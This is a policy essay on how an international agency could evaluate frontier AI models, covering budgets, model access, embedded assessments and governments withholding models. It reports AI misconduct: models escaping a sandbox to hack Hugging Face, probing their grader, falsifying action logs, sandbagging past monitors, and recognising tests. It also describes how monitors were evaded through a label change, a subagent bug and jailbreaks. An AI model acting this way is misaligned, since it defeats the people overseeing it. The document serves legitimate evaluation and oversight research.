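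Most of the other problems got between two and five attempts, and Astra solved none of them. After three failures, the true success rate on a problem could still be as high as 63%. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. It is unclear how much of the difference came from a better model and how much from a bigger budget. Epoch had already complained in September that companies disclose little about the experiments behind their most impressive results. An agency that reported Astra's 3% in September would have described its own test accurately but could have misled governments about what OpenAI would be able to do a month later.

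### Whose machines?

An agency can get the computing power for a test by sending its questions to the model through the developer's interface, as Epoch did, by renting machines from a cloud company, or by buying its own. Renting or buying machines is enough for models whose weights anyone can download. For a closed model, the agency first needs to get the weights.

| | Developer's interface | Rented machines | Agency's own machines |
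|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The developer | The agency, on the cloud company's machines | The agency |
| Who sets the price? | The developer | The cloud company | The agency pays for chips, power and staff |
| What limits the speed? | The developer's usage limits | The number of chips for rent | The number of chips it owns |
| Who can stop the test? | The developer | The cloud company, or its government | The host country's government |
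| Who could see the questions? | The developer, unless it agrees not to keep them | In principle, the cloud company | The agency alone |

Even a friendly developer can disrupt a test through its prices. OpenAI had not published Astra's price when Epoch ran the mathematics test, so Epoch's software charged the attempts at the rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half the real price. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that attempts that should have stopped at $300 actually spent $545 to $572. Epoch recalculated the costs and disqualified one solution that had cost $405. It couldn't correct for the effect on Astra's behaviour, because Astra could see its remaining budget and had planned its work around the wrong figure.

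Limits on how fast a tester can use a model matter when access is short. To finish AISI's 355 hacking attempts in four days, an agency might need to process about 3 million tokens a minute, and the developer would decide whether to allow that speed. Long attempts are a bigger problem. For example, one of Astra's solutions took 84 hours of working time, so a tester with four days could have made only one such attempt at each task, with no time to learn from it.

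The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, US, EU and Japan but not China, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The document advises evaluators to consider keeping test questions private so that they don't end up in a model's training data. Evaluators who test a model through its developer's interface depend on a contract to keep the questions private.

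The network warns that a badly configured copy of a model can perform worse than the original, particularly when evaluators host it themselves. It suggests checking that early results roughly match the developer's reported scores or other published tests. For an unreleased model, the developer's scores may be the only ones that exist, so an agency could end up using the company's numbers to decide whether its own setup was working. The agency would do better to ask the company for a few sample inputs and outputs, which would show whether the copy works without revealing what score to expect.

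In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. These shares are rough, because the data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the total and companies have built a great deal since. The shares would matter greatly to an agency that wanted to train models, but testing takes far less than even 10% of the world's supply. An agency could rent or buy enough chips outside both countries, which would keep either government from switching the machines off but would not oblige a developer in California to hand over its weights.

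### Stretching a small budget

The French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security advises evaluators who can't afford every test to begin with the decision that the test will inform and ask which results would change it, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institute recommends starting with light tests to see whether there is anything to pursue, and stating the limitations plainly at the end. If member states would convene after a single successful robbery, the agency should stop testing a model at its first success and save its money for models that keep failing.

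The network gives more practical guidance. It advises evaluators to make small trial runs to catch faults before paying for a full one, and to work out in advance how many tasks and attempts they need for the precision they want. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records an earlier agreement among members that even evaluators with few resources should check their results for errors, for example by reading transcripts. But the network hasn't settled whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, or what an evaluator with few resources should drop first. The guidance also leaves out tests of agents and of safeguards, which an agency worried about bank robberies would need most.

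Researchers at the European Commission plot how much different versions of a test reveal against the burden each imposes. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* (2026) explains that some versions aren't worth requiring, because another test is at least as informative for no more effort. AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, raising the token limit until the model stops reaching harder tasks. It is also trying to predict the results of runs that need a lot of computing power from runs that need less. Until those predictions are reliable, an agency that runs out of money while the success rate is still climbing should publish the curve and present the last success rate as a minimum.

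Suppose an agency had $250,000 to spend on tokens for each new model. It could run AISI's 71 hacking tasks five times each for $21,300, even at the highest cost per attempt, and repeat them on a rival model for a fair comparison. It could establish that a model has a dangerous ability, often for a few hundred dollars. At $10 an attempt, it could put a 1% upper bound on the success rate for each of the 71 tasks, with some money left over. If it instead spent the whole sum on the bank and every attempt failed, it could conclude that an attacker using the same methods should expect to spend at least about $83,000 per success.

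That finding would reassure a bank about petty criminals, but much less about a hostile state, which could spend more and work harder to draw out the model's abilities. McFadyen and colleagues similarly argue that results at low budgets show what poorly resourced attackers could do, and results at high budgets show what well-resourced ones could. The finding would also go out of date. According to the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Even at the slowest of those rates, an $83,000 robbery would cost about $9,000 a year later.

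## How much access to a model does an agency need?

An agency has little use for a token budget until a developer gives it a model to test. The developer might offer the version that customers use, a version without safeguards, or the chance to work in its offices. How much access the agency should ask for depends on which claim it wants to check.

### From the public model to the company's offices

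With black-box access to the public version, the agency has the same access as any customer. If it gets the model to rob the copied bank, it has shown that a customer could too. If the model refuses or a filter blocks the attempt, the agency has learned something about the safeguards but can't tell whether the model could rob the bank without them.

Developers can also supply a "helpful-only" version of a model, which doesn't refuse requests, and switch off the filters around it. A failed test is then better evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the model didn't refuse the task. An agency needs this version to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but can't use it to judge the safeguards, which the developer has removed.

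Logs record what the model did, and its chain of thought is the reasoning it writes down as it works. With both, an agency can usually settle whether a failed robbery was a refusal, a broken test or a lack of skill. Reading the reasoning also helps to catch misconduct. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR study of monitors, which are AI systems that look for bad behaviour in the records of other AI systems. The monitors caught 52% of cases on average without the reasoning and 80% with it. But a model may have bad intentions that it doesn't write down. According to tests by OpenAI and AISI, GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes. If no bad intentions appear in Astra's chain of thought, that is therefore weaker evidence that it had none than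 it would be for GPT-5.6.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. A developer can offer it through an interface without handing over the weights. If the developer claims that a thief would struggle to remove the model's refusals, the agency can try to remove them by fine-tuning and report how long it took. Fine-tuning may also bring out an ability that the model is holding back. But a tester who trains a model on a task until it succeeds can't be sure whether the training uncovered the ability or taught it. That hardly matters if the agency is worried about a thief with plenty of time, who could do the same training, but it matters a lot if the agency is judging the model that customers will use.

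White-box access lets testers examine a model's internal workings. Even a limited version, called grey-box access, can save a great deal of testing. If a model gives the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 3% of the time, a black-box tester needs about 100 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A tester who can see the probability the model assigns to each answer needs only one try. This helps much less with a task such as a robbery, which takes thousands of tokens and can succeed by many routes. Full white-box access also gives testers gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Testers can use gradients to search systematically for prompts that defeat the model's refusals, and finding one would disprove a claim that no such prompt exists. Even full access to the model doesn't show testers what the company's staff do with it.

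Evaluators need employee-like access inside the company to check whether it really monitors its own AI agents. Their findings may go out of date soon after they leave.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* groups these kinds of access, together with information about the model, into three levels. It suggests black-box access for minor updates, some view of the internals for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access for cases such as when a release decision depends on the evaluation. By that standard, an agency whose findings could make governments convene would often need the highest level. The paper matches that level to what the EU's code of practice calls "more innovative" processes, beyond "best practice" and "the state of the art". EU officials may soon be able to demand that much access under draft rules that cover weights,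 the infrastructure that runs the model and every level of access that a company gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the draft. The EU's AI Act mentions only software interfaces and further "technical means and tools", including source code.

### The evaluators' own minimum

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. One of its "minimum operating conditions" is enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics being tested. The public model could be enough for a team testing safeguards, but probably not for one testing hidden abilities. AEF-1 also gives a guideline of 20 business days for an independent evaluation and a list of questions about the test conditions and any conflicts of interest.

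Tying access to the claim is sensible, but it leaves the company and the evaluator to argue over how much is sufficient, and the company usually has more bargaining power. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five days with Astra and cut back what it planned to test, then got four days. An official at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. AEF-1 doesn't prevent any of this, but its questions let a reader see how far an evaluation fell short, and an agency could refuse to rely on an evaluation that left them unanswered.

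### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The system checked only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The evaluator could remove the label by changing one setting, which made the agent's work much less likely to be reviewed. Because of another bug, the system missed subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do parts of a job. Basic jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its instructions, reliably fooled the monitors, even after a warning about the attack.

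Anthropic fixed the subagent bug within 24 hours of hearing about it. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An agency with the model's weights, its own data centre and an unlimited budget would not have found the flaw, because it wasn't in the model.

The assessment was small, with one person looking at some of the monitoring. METR's published account doesn't mention testing whether anyone acted on the monitors' alerts, or describe a procedure to follow if Anthropic declined to fix a fault. METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a follow-up. Companies keep changing their monitoring, so a finding from March may not describe the system in June.

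### Six days at OpenAI

METR's second embedded assessment followed an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of internal models in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models escaped through a weakness in a package proxy, a server that supplies software to the machines inside, and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent activity went unmonitored, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

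METR visited OpenAI with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up questions and fill gaps in early drafts of the report. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board. This was far too much for people to read, so AI agents did much of the analysis. The tokens cost about $400,000, more than the imaginary agency's whole budget of $250,000 per model.

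The evaluators found that one of the models' main motives was to understand how the program that graded them worked. The models had also learned to falsify the record of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts (roughly 90), the recorded commands and results might not match what the agent had done. The evaluators estimated that another 10% of the agents' activity was missing because machines had reset or runs had ended early.

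The evaluators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They could read what the model did, but they couldn't change its instructions and rerun it to test their explanation of its motives. The AI agents that did much of the reading were often unreliable. The agreement also let OpenAI remove any non-public information from the report except a description of the engagement's scope and terms. METR and Redwood explained how much the redactions mattered, which helps in judging the conclusions, but readers still can't see the missing evidence.

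An agency could have learned a great deal about what happened from OpenAI's logs, but the agents under investigation had written some of them, so better access would have only partly solved the problem. Hugging Face's own records would have been a useful check, as the Australian government's server logs were in the Medicare case.

### When the model knows it is in a test

A replica of a bank built for testing has fake customers, tidy files and an unusually clear path to the money, so a capable model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that this evaluation awareness could let a model capable of deception pass as harmless.

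Suppose a model used to audit a bank's accounts would steal money in 5% of real audits, but never when it recognises a test. The table shows how many test runs an agency would need for a 95% chance of catching it stealing at least once.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misconduct the agency sees | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 59 |
| 20% | 4% | 74 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 598 |
| 99% | 0.05% | 5,990 |
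| All | 0% | No number is enough |

If the model is aware of being tested in only a small share of runs, the agency needs a few extra runs. As that share approaches 100%, the agency needs ever more computing power, and in the last row no amount is enough. The agency also can't tell from the outside which row it is in.

Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how this recognition grew during the training of OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, the rate at which o3 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during a stage of training meant to improve its abilities. Those figures count only suspicions that o3 wrote down, so the true rate may have been higher. They also don't show that o3 behaved better when it suspected a test.

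OpenAI's September 2026 system card for Astra reports that the model, when instructed to, can deliberately do badly on a test in ways that escape the monitors built to catch this. The card does not show that Astra chooses to do so. Anthropic had a more worrying result with a model it had trained to chase rewards at any cost. The company's automated tests for bad behaviour did not detect how badly misaligned the model was, although the model showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

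Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is less alarmed, telling NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. The Hugging Face attack also shows that a model's focus on a test can make it behave worse, since those models broke into a real company partly to find out how the scorer worked. Evaluation awareness makes a clean result from an outside test hard to interpret, even though it doesn't always make a model look safer than it is.

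With deeper access, evaluators no longer have to rely on staged tests. Inside the company, they can read logs of the model's ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise, although the model may still know that it is being monitored. They can also test copies of the model saved during training. Charnock and colleagues cite an argument by Apollo Research that scheming, in which a model pretends to follow instructions while pursuing another aim, can increase during training and then become hard to detect as the model learns to word its reasoning innocently. An agency that saw only the finished model would miss that increase. Apollo Research also wants evaluators to have white-box access, so that they don't have to rely only on what the model writes. None of these methods yet lets an agency reliably tell when a model is behaving well only because it has spotted a test.

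### What the companies have promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access". Its members would have desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. At the end of the month, executives of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a White House document whose pledges included working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. All of these promises are voluntary.

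Anthropic's first partner for this was the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. NPR reports that neither firm acknowledged the potential conflict of interest in its press release.

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research centre GovAI, set out seven choices that would decide what such promises are worth.

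| Choice | What they recommend |
|---|---|
| What to examine | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can reach, and whether models behave as intended |
| Sources of information | Systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long | Continuously |
| When | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
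| Terms | Written before the work starts, covering access, security, independence and legal protection |
| Publication | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Serious concerns | First to a named senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body |

Continuous access would keep findings up to date. It would also stop a company from inviting evaluators only when it expects good news, as it can with one-off reviews. But it ties up scarce staff and gives evaluators time to grow friendly with the people they assess. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings from time to time.

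The last row would matter most to an international agency. Charnock and colleagues want the most serious unresolved concerns to reach a government body eventually, but they think this will be difficult to arrange while assessments are voluntary. An agency exists to report such concerns to governments, so a company that accepts METR in its offices might still refuse the agency, even if both asked for the same laptops and logs.

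### Why developers object

One objection to deep access is the risk of theft. Evaluators who work remotely need credentials that travel over the internet, and an attacker who stole them might be able to copy the weights, remove the safeguards or insert a hidden fault. This is a good reason to bring evaluators on site, where they can use company machines under supervision. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report from 2024, proposed software interfaces as a way to let researchers study a system while keeping its components out of reach. But interfaces can leak information too, because the probabilities that help a grey-box tester can also let a rival estimate a model's size and design.

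Working on site creates a different risk, because evaluators may overhear how a company trains its models or what it plans to build, and then go to work for a competitor. Developers could restrict evaluators to certain systems and rooms, check what they take out and require a waiting period before they join a rival. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under such rules could in some respects be a smaller risk than employees, who may be able to leave for a competitor directly. That seems right for a team that assesses one company, but an international agency would assess several, and its staff would carry what they learned at one developer to the next. The agency would probably need a separate team for each developer, which would make it harder to compare companies.

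The legal worry is harder to answer. An evaluator's report can end up in court. A US judge, for example, ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's analysis of a data breach. Confidentiality agreements and careful redaction reduce the risk, and a company can promise not to sue evaluators who stay within agreed limits. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will largely have to accept the remaining risk, since an assessment that couldn't uncover anything embarrassing would be worthless. They also point out that voluntary assessments leave the companies that agree to them more exposed than the ones that refuse. This is a better argument for making assessments compulsory than for limiting them.

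Assessments also take up the developer's staff time, because employees have to vet the visitors, set up their machines and answer their questions. Standard contracts and a single contact person would help, and much of the work resembles what a company does for any new employee. The burden on evaluators is probably heavier, because few organisations are qualified to do this work. An agency that wanted continuous teams at several developers would compete for the same people.

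### Access on the company's terms

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a fair point in its title, because an evaluator can have the access it needs and still produce a report that the company has shaped. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should define their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the company's chosen methods. If Anthropic had decided which attacks METR could try on its monitors, METR might have produced a reassuring report after its three weeks.

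Control over publication matters as much. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep the final say over their reports. They would give the company a narrow right to remove sensitive details, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI's rights over the Hugging Face report went much further. The paper also describes an exit clause, which would let a company withdraw before publication so that the public learned only that a review had taken place. Such a clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but an agency that accepted one would bring back selective reporting.

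A company can influence an evaluator without censoring it. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. It takes no other payment from AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the members to decide when that is.

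For a May 2026 report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a long questionnaire from METR and gave it non-public information, without requiring the right to approve what it wrote. Even so, METR noted that the published version left out some supporting context without marking each gap. An agency could do better with a legal right to visit developers, choose its own tests and publish its findings, although a developer's government could still forbid the visit. Illinois has taken a step in that direction with SB 315, a law that requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules, though the developers still choose the auditor.

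## What happens when a company or its government withholds a model?

A company that lets evaluators into its offices can still withhold its next model from them, and its government can tell it to do so. Britain faced this problem in autumn 2026.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests frontier models, according to a Bloomberg story on NDTV Profit, but it depends on companies to volunteer them. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the government would give it statutory powers. The minister, Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Voluntary agreements had served the institute well. It had tested over 30 models by October 2025, according to another written answer, Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In June 2026 a minister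 told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### From September to December

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of its cybersecurity model that only approved partners may use. The Financial Times reported that the UK's AISI had not received it before launch, although comparable US organisations had. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received the model before launch, but noted that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government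 review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic's position was that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to an AISI letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Neither government seems to have confirmed it on the record. Politico's source in the administration was anonymous, both companies declined to comment and the White House did not reply. The unnamed US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners,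 and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had early access to Mythos, Fable and Astra, so the official's claim can be true only if US agencies tested each of them first.

Some outlets, such as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, present the request as the reason AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. They may be right, but Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision, and the reports do not date the request. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far. Anthropic did write in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access, including some abroad, which hints at government involvement.

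The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in a speech in London that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He spoke of working with the US government and the companies "to retain access", which suggests that Britain had never lost it. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss. Narayan did not list all the models under test, and the one he named was not from OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies that had reportedly received the request.

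In early December, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which were better evidence that access was working. The model had beaten the institute's most advanced hacking test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using $50 worth of tokens, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version. It is still unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

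When journalists asked Narayan in October how long the arrangement would last, he said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that anyone who relies on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Who refused?

AISI's staff, computers and tests were no worse in September than in August, so doing its job better would not have preserved its access. On 24 October the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for expertise and computing power, but it will not give the institute a right of access to any model.

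If Politico's report is accurate, the US government made the decision, not AISI or the companies. The government was free to interfere because AISI's voluntary agreements were with the companies, and it had promised AISI nothing itself. An international agency with similar agreements would be in the same position, however good its relations with the companies.

An agency might also struggle to find out who had refused. A company can let people assume that its government forbade it to share a model, while the government can say that companies take part voluntarily. In July two people told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the list of partners allowed to use their restricted models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", as The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*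 reports. The agency would not know whether to lobby the company or the government. It could request a written reason from every company that refuses, and publish a list of the models it has not seen.

Britain does not publish a list of the companies that have given AISI early access to their models. When a member of parliament asked for their names in January 2026, the government replied that it "does not give a running commentary" on models under test, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Other countries that rely on AISI therefore cannot tell whether its silence about a model means that the institute found nothing alarming or never had the model.

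The importance of one withheld model is easy to exaggerate, since AISI tested Astra at about the same time and the reported ban ended within weeks. But Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote after the Mythos 5.1 report that any UK strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The events of June support him. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the US government placed an export control order on Anthropic, and the company withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Washington lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. So foreigners lost access to leading American models twice in four months, and both times they regained at least some of it.

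### Agreement, law or treaty

An agency could base its access on voluntary agreements, the laws of places where a company sells its models, or a treaty. The table shows how each would apply to a model like Mythos 5.1.

| Basis | If the company refuses | If the company's government forbids access |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The agency goes without | The agency goes without |
| Law of the market | The company risks a fine or a ban, but only if it sells the model there | The company must break one country's law or leave the other's market |
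| Treaty that the home state has joined | The home state must make the company comply | The home state breaks the treaty or has to leave it |

Voluntary agreements also govern testing within the United States. In May the government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said that those with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order of 2 June then asked for a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which the White House completed in early August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Participating developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners get them. The threshold for inclusion is classified. The director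 of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out. If Washington told an international agency that a model was below the threshold, the agency could not check this.

The order promised that the voluntary process would not become a "licensing regime", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. But about two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had just seen Anthropic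 withdraw its best models, which gave it a good reason to agree. An international agency would have no export controls to back its requests.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, describes it as self-regulation. The accord promises outside auditors, but a foreign tester cannot use that promise to demand access. The US government may be moving towards firmer rules at home. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

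The European Union relies on law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which apply to models that companies place on the EU market. The Commission can demand documents and fine a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading ones. It can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents don't settle whether the company is complying or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

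The Commission does not appear to have forced a company to open a model so far. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and still did not have Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web. ENISA does not hold the Commission's powers under the Act, so its experience is weak evidence of how well they will work. Britain's AISI got access to Anthropic's models before ENISA did, though it had no power to compel any company. It had spent almost three years making itself useful to the companies, and for now that seems to have been more effective than legal powers.

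The Act would probably not have given the Commission access to Mythos 5.1 either. If no organisation outside the United States had the model, Anthropic had hardly placed it on the EU market. The law is therefore weakest for models that a company or its government keeps in its own country, which may be the most dangerous ones. It does provide some early warning, because a company that intends to sell a model in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10²⁵ operations. But it does not require an official test before release.

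Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, called for mandatory testing after the Mythos 5.1 report, saying that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". Mandatory testing would have helped Britain if only Anthropic had been unwilling to share the model. If the US government had forbidden the company to share it, a British law could only have kept Mythos 5.1 off the British market, where Anthropic was not selling it.

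Only a treaty would bind a government that can order companies to withhold models, much as states that accept nuclear inspectors promise to let them in. It would also make a refusal visible, because a government that blocked the agency would have to openly break the treaty or withdraw from it. Britain never got such a clear refusal. But a treaty binds only the states that join, and Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Any treaty he accepted would probably contain an exception for national security, and in September Washington gave security as its reason for withholding models from Britain.

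### The home state's argument

Washington has a serious reason for withholding a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, since whoever gets it first has an advantage in attacking or repairing systems. If American agencies have it before anyone else, they can fix their own systems before a foreign government, or a thief who has stolen the model from that government, can exploit the flaws. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A few weeks' head start would have been valuable then.

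Theft is also a concern. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that the AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, as Butcher reports. The risk of theft is a weaker objection to a tester who sends questions to the company's servers and never holds the weights. But a tester with access to a version without safeguards could still use it to look for faults in American systems, so the US government would have to trust the agency's staff as well as its computers.

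The PHP flaws also show the limits of the argument, because websites everywhere had them. If only American agencies had known about the flaws, everyone else would have stayed exposed while those agencies fixed their own systems.

An agency could accept a head start with a fixed end. How long it should last depends on how quickly governments can make repairs. Narayan said that a British government service had cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The 30 days in the American framework would be too short at the old speed but more than enough at the new one.

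The agency would still need time for its own evaluation. AEF-1 suggests 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days. If the agency started after a 30-day American review, release would wait about 58 days, which companies in a race would resist. If both tested at once, release would wait only 30 days, but the agency would see the model before the Americans had finished their repairs. As a compromise, the agency could start after ten days and be required to report any weakness in American systems to Washington first. Washington might accept this arrangement more readily with a close ally than with an agency that has Chinese staff.

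### What an agency could bargain with

The obvious response is for the agency's member states to keep any untested model off their markets. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, a quarter of it in those states. A three-month delay there would cost it at most about $3.1 billion, while the same delay in a single country that supplied 2% of its revenue would cost it at most $250 million. The real losses would be much smaller, since most customers would go on paying for the older model. Even so, a large group of countries could give a company good reason to lobby its own government for permission to share the model.

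A ban on untested models would also hurt the members, whose banks and hospitals would go without a tool that could find their weak points before attackers do. In two British government pilots, frontier AI helped to identify and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities. The United States can also use access as leverage against other countries, as foreign users discovered in June when they lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A ban would do little to a government that was already prepared to withhold its companies' models from foreign users.

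An agency might get further by offering findings that others want. In April AISI reported that a preview of Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The UK government used the institute's tests in an open letter warning business leaders that AI's hacking ability was growing faster than expected. That month the technology secretary said many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The United States has something to gain too. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote that AISI has more overall capacity than its US counterpart.

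But an agency gives up some of this leverage whenever it publishes. The think tank CEPA counts AISI's published methods and findings among its strengths, yet even governments that have refused it a model can read them. An agency could send early, detailed findings only to the states and companies that cooperate. It would be wrong to take this very far, because the agency exists to warn people, and a hospital in an uncooperative country needs to know about a dangerous flaw as much as any other hospital.

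Reciprocity could persuade the governments that matter most. The United States and China would presumably each like to know what the other's best models can do, so each might admit inspectors if the other did. At present, Washington's gain from such a bargain would be limited because anyone can download many of the strongest Chinese models. These include Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which in July matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark. American testers need China's permission only for models that its companies have not released. The American review likewise covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

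None of these levers clearly explains why Britain regained access. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, and Narayan credited talks that included a gathering of AI developers with King Charles in Scotland. The head of an international agency could also lobby, but would not have the help of a monarch or an alliance with Washington.

### Countries that host no developer

Most of the countries that signed the September appeal have no leading developer, so they have nothing to offer in a reciprocal deal over models. They still face the risks. Australia had no say over the OpenAI agent that broke into its Medicare portal.

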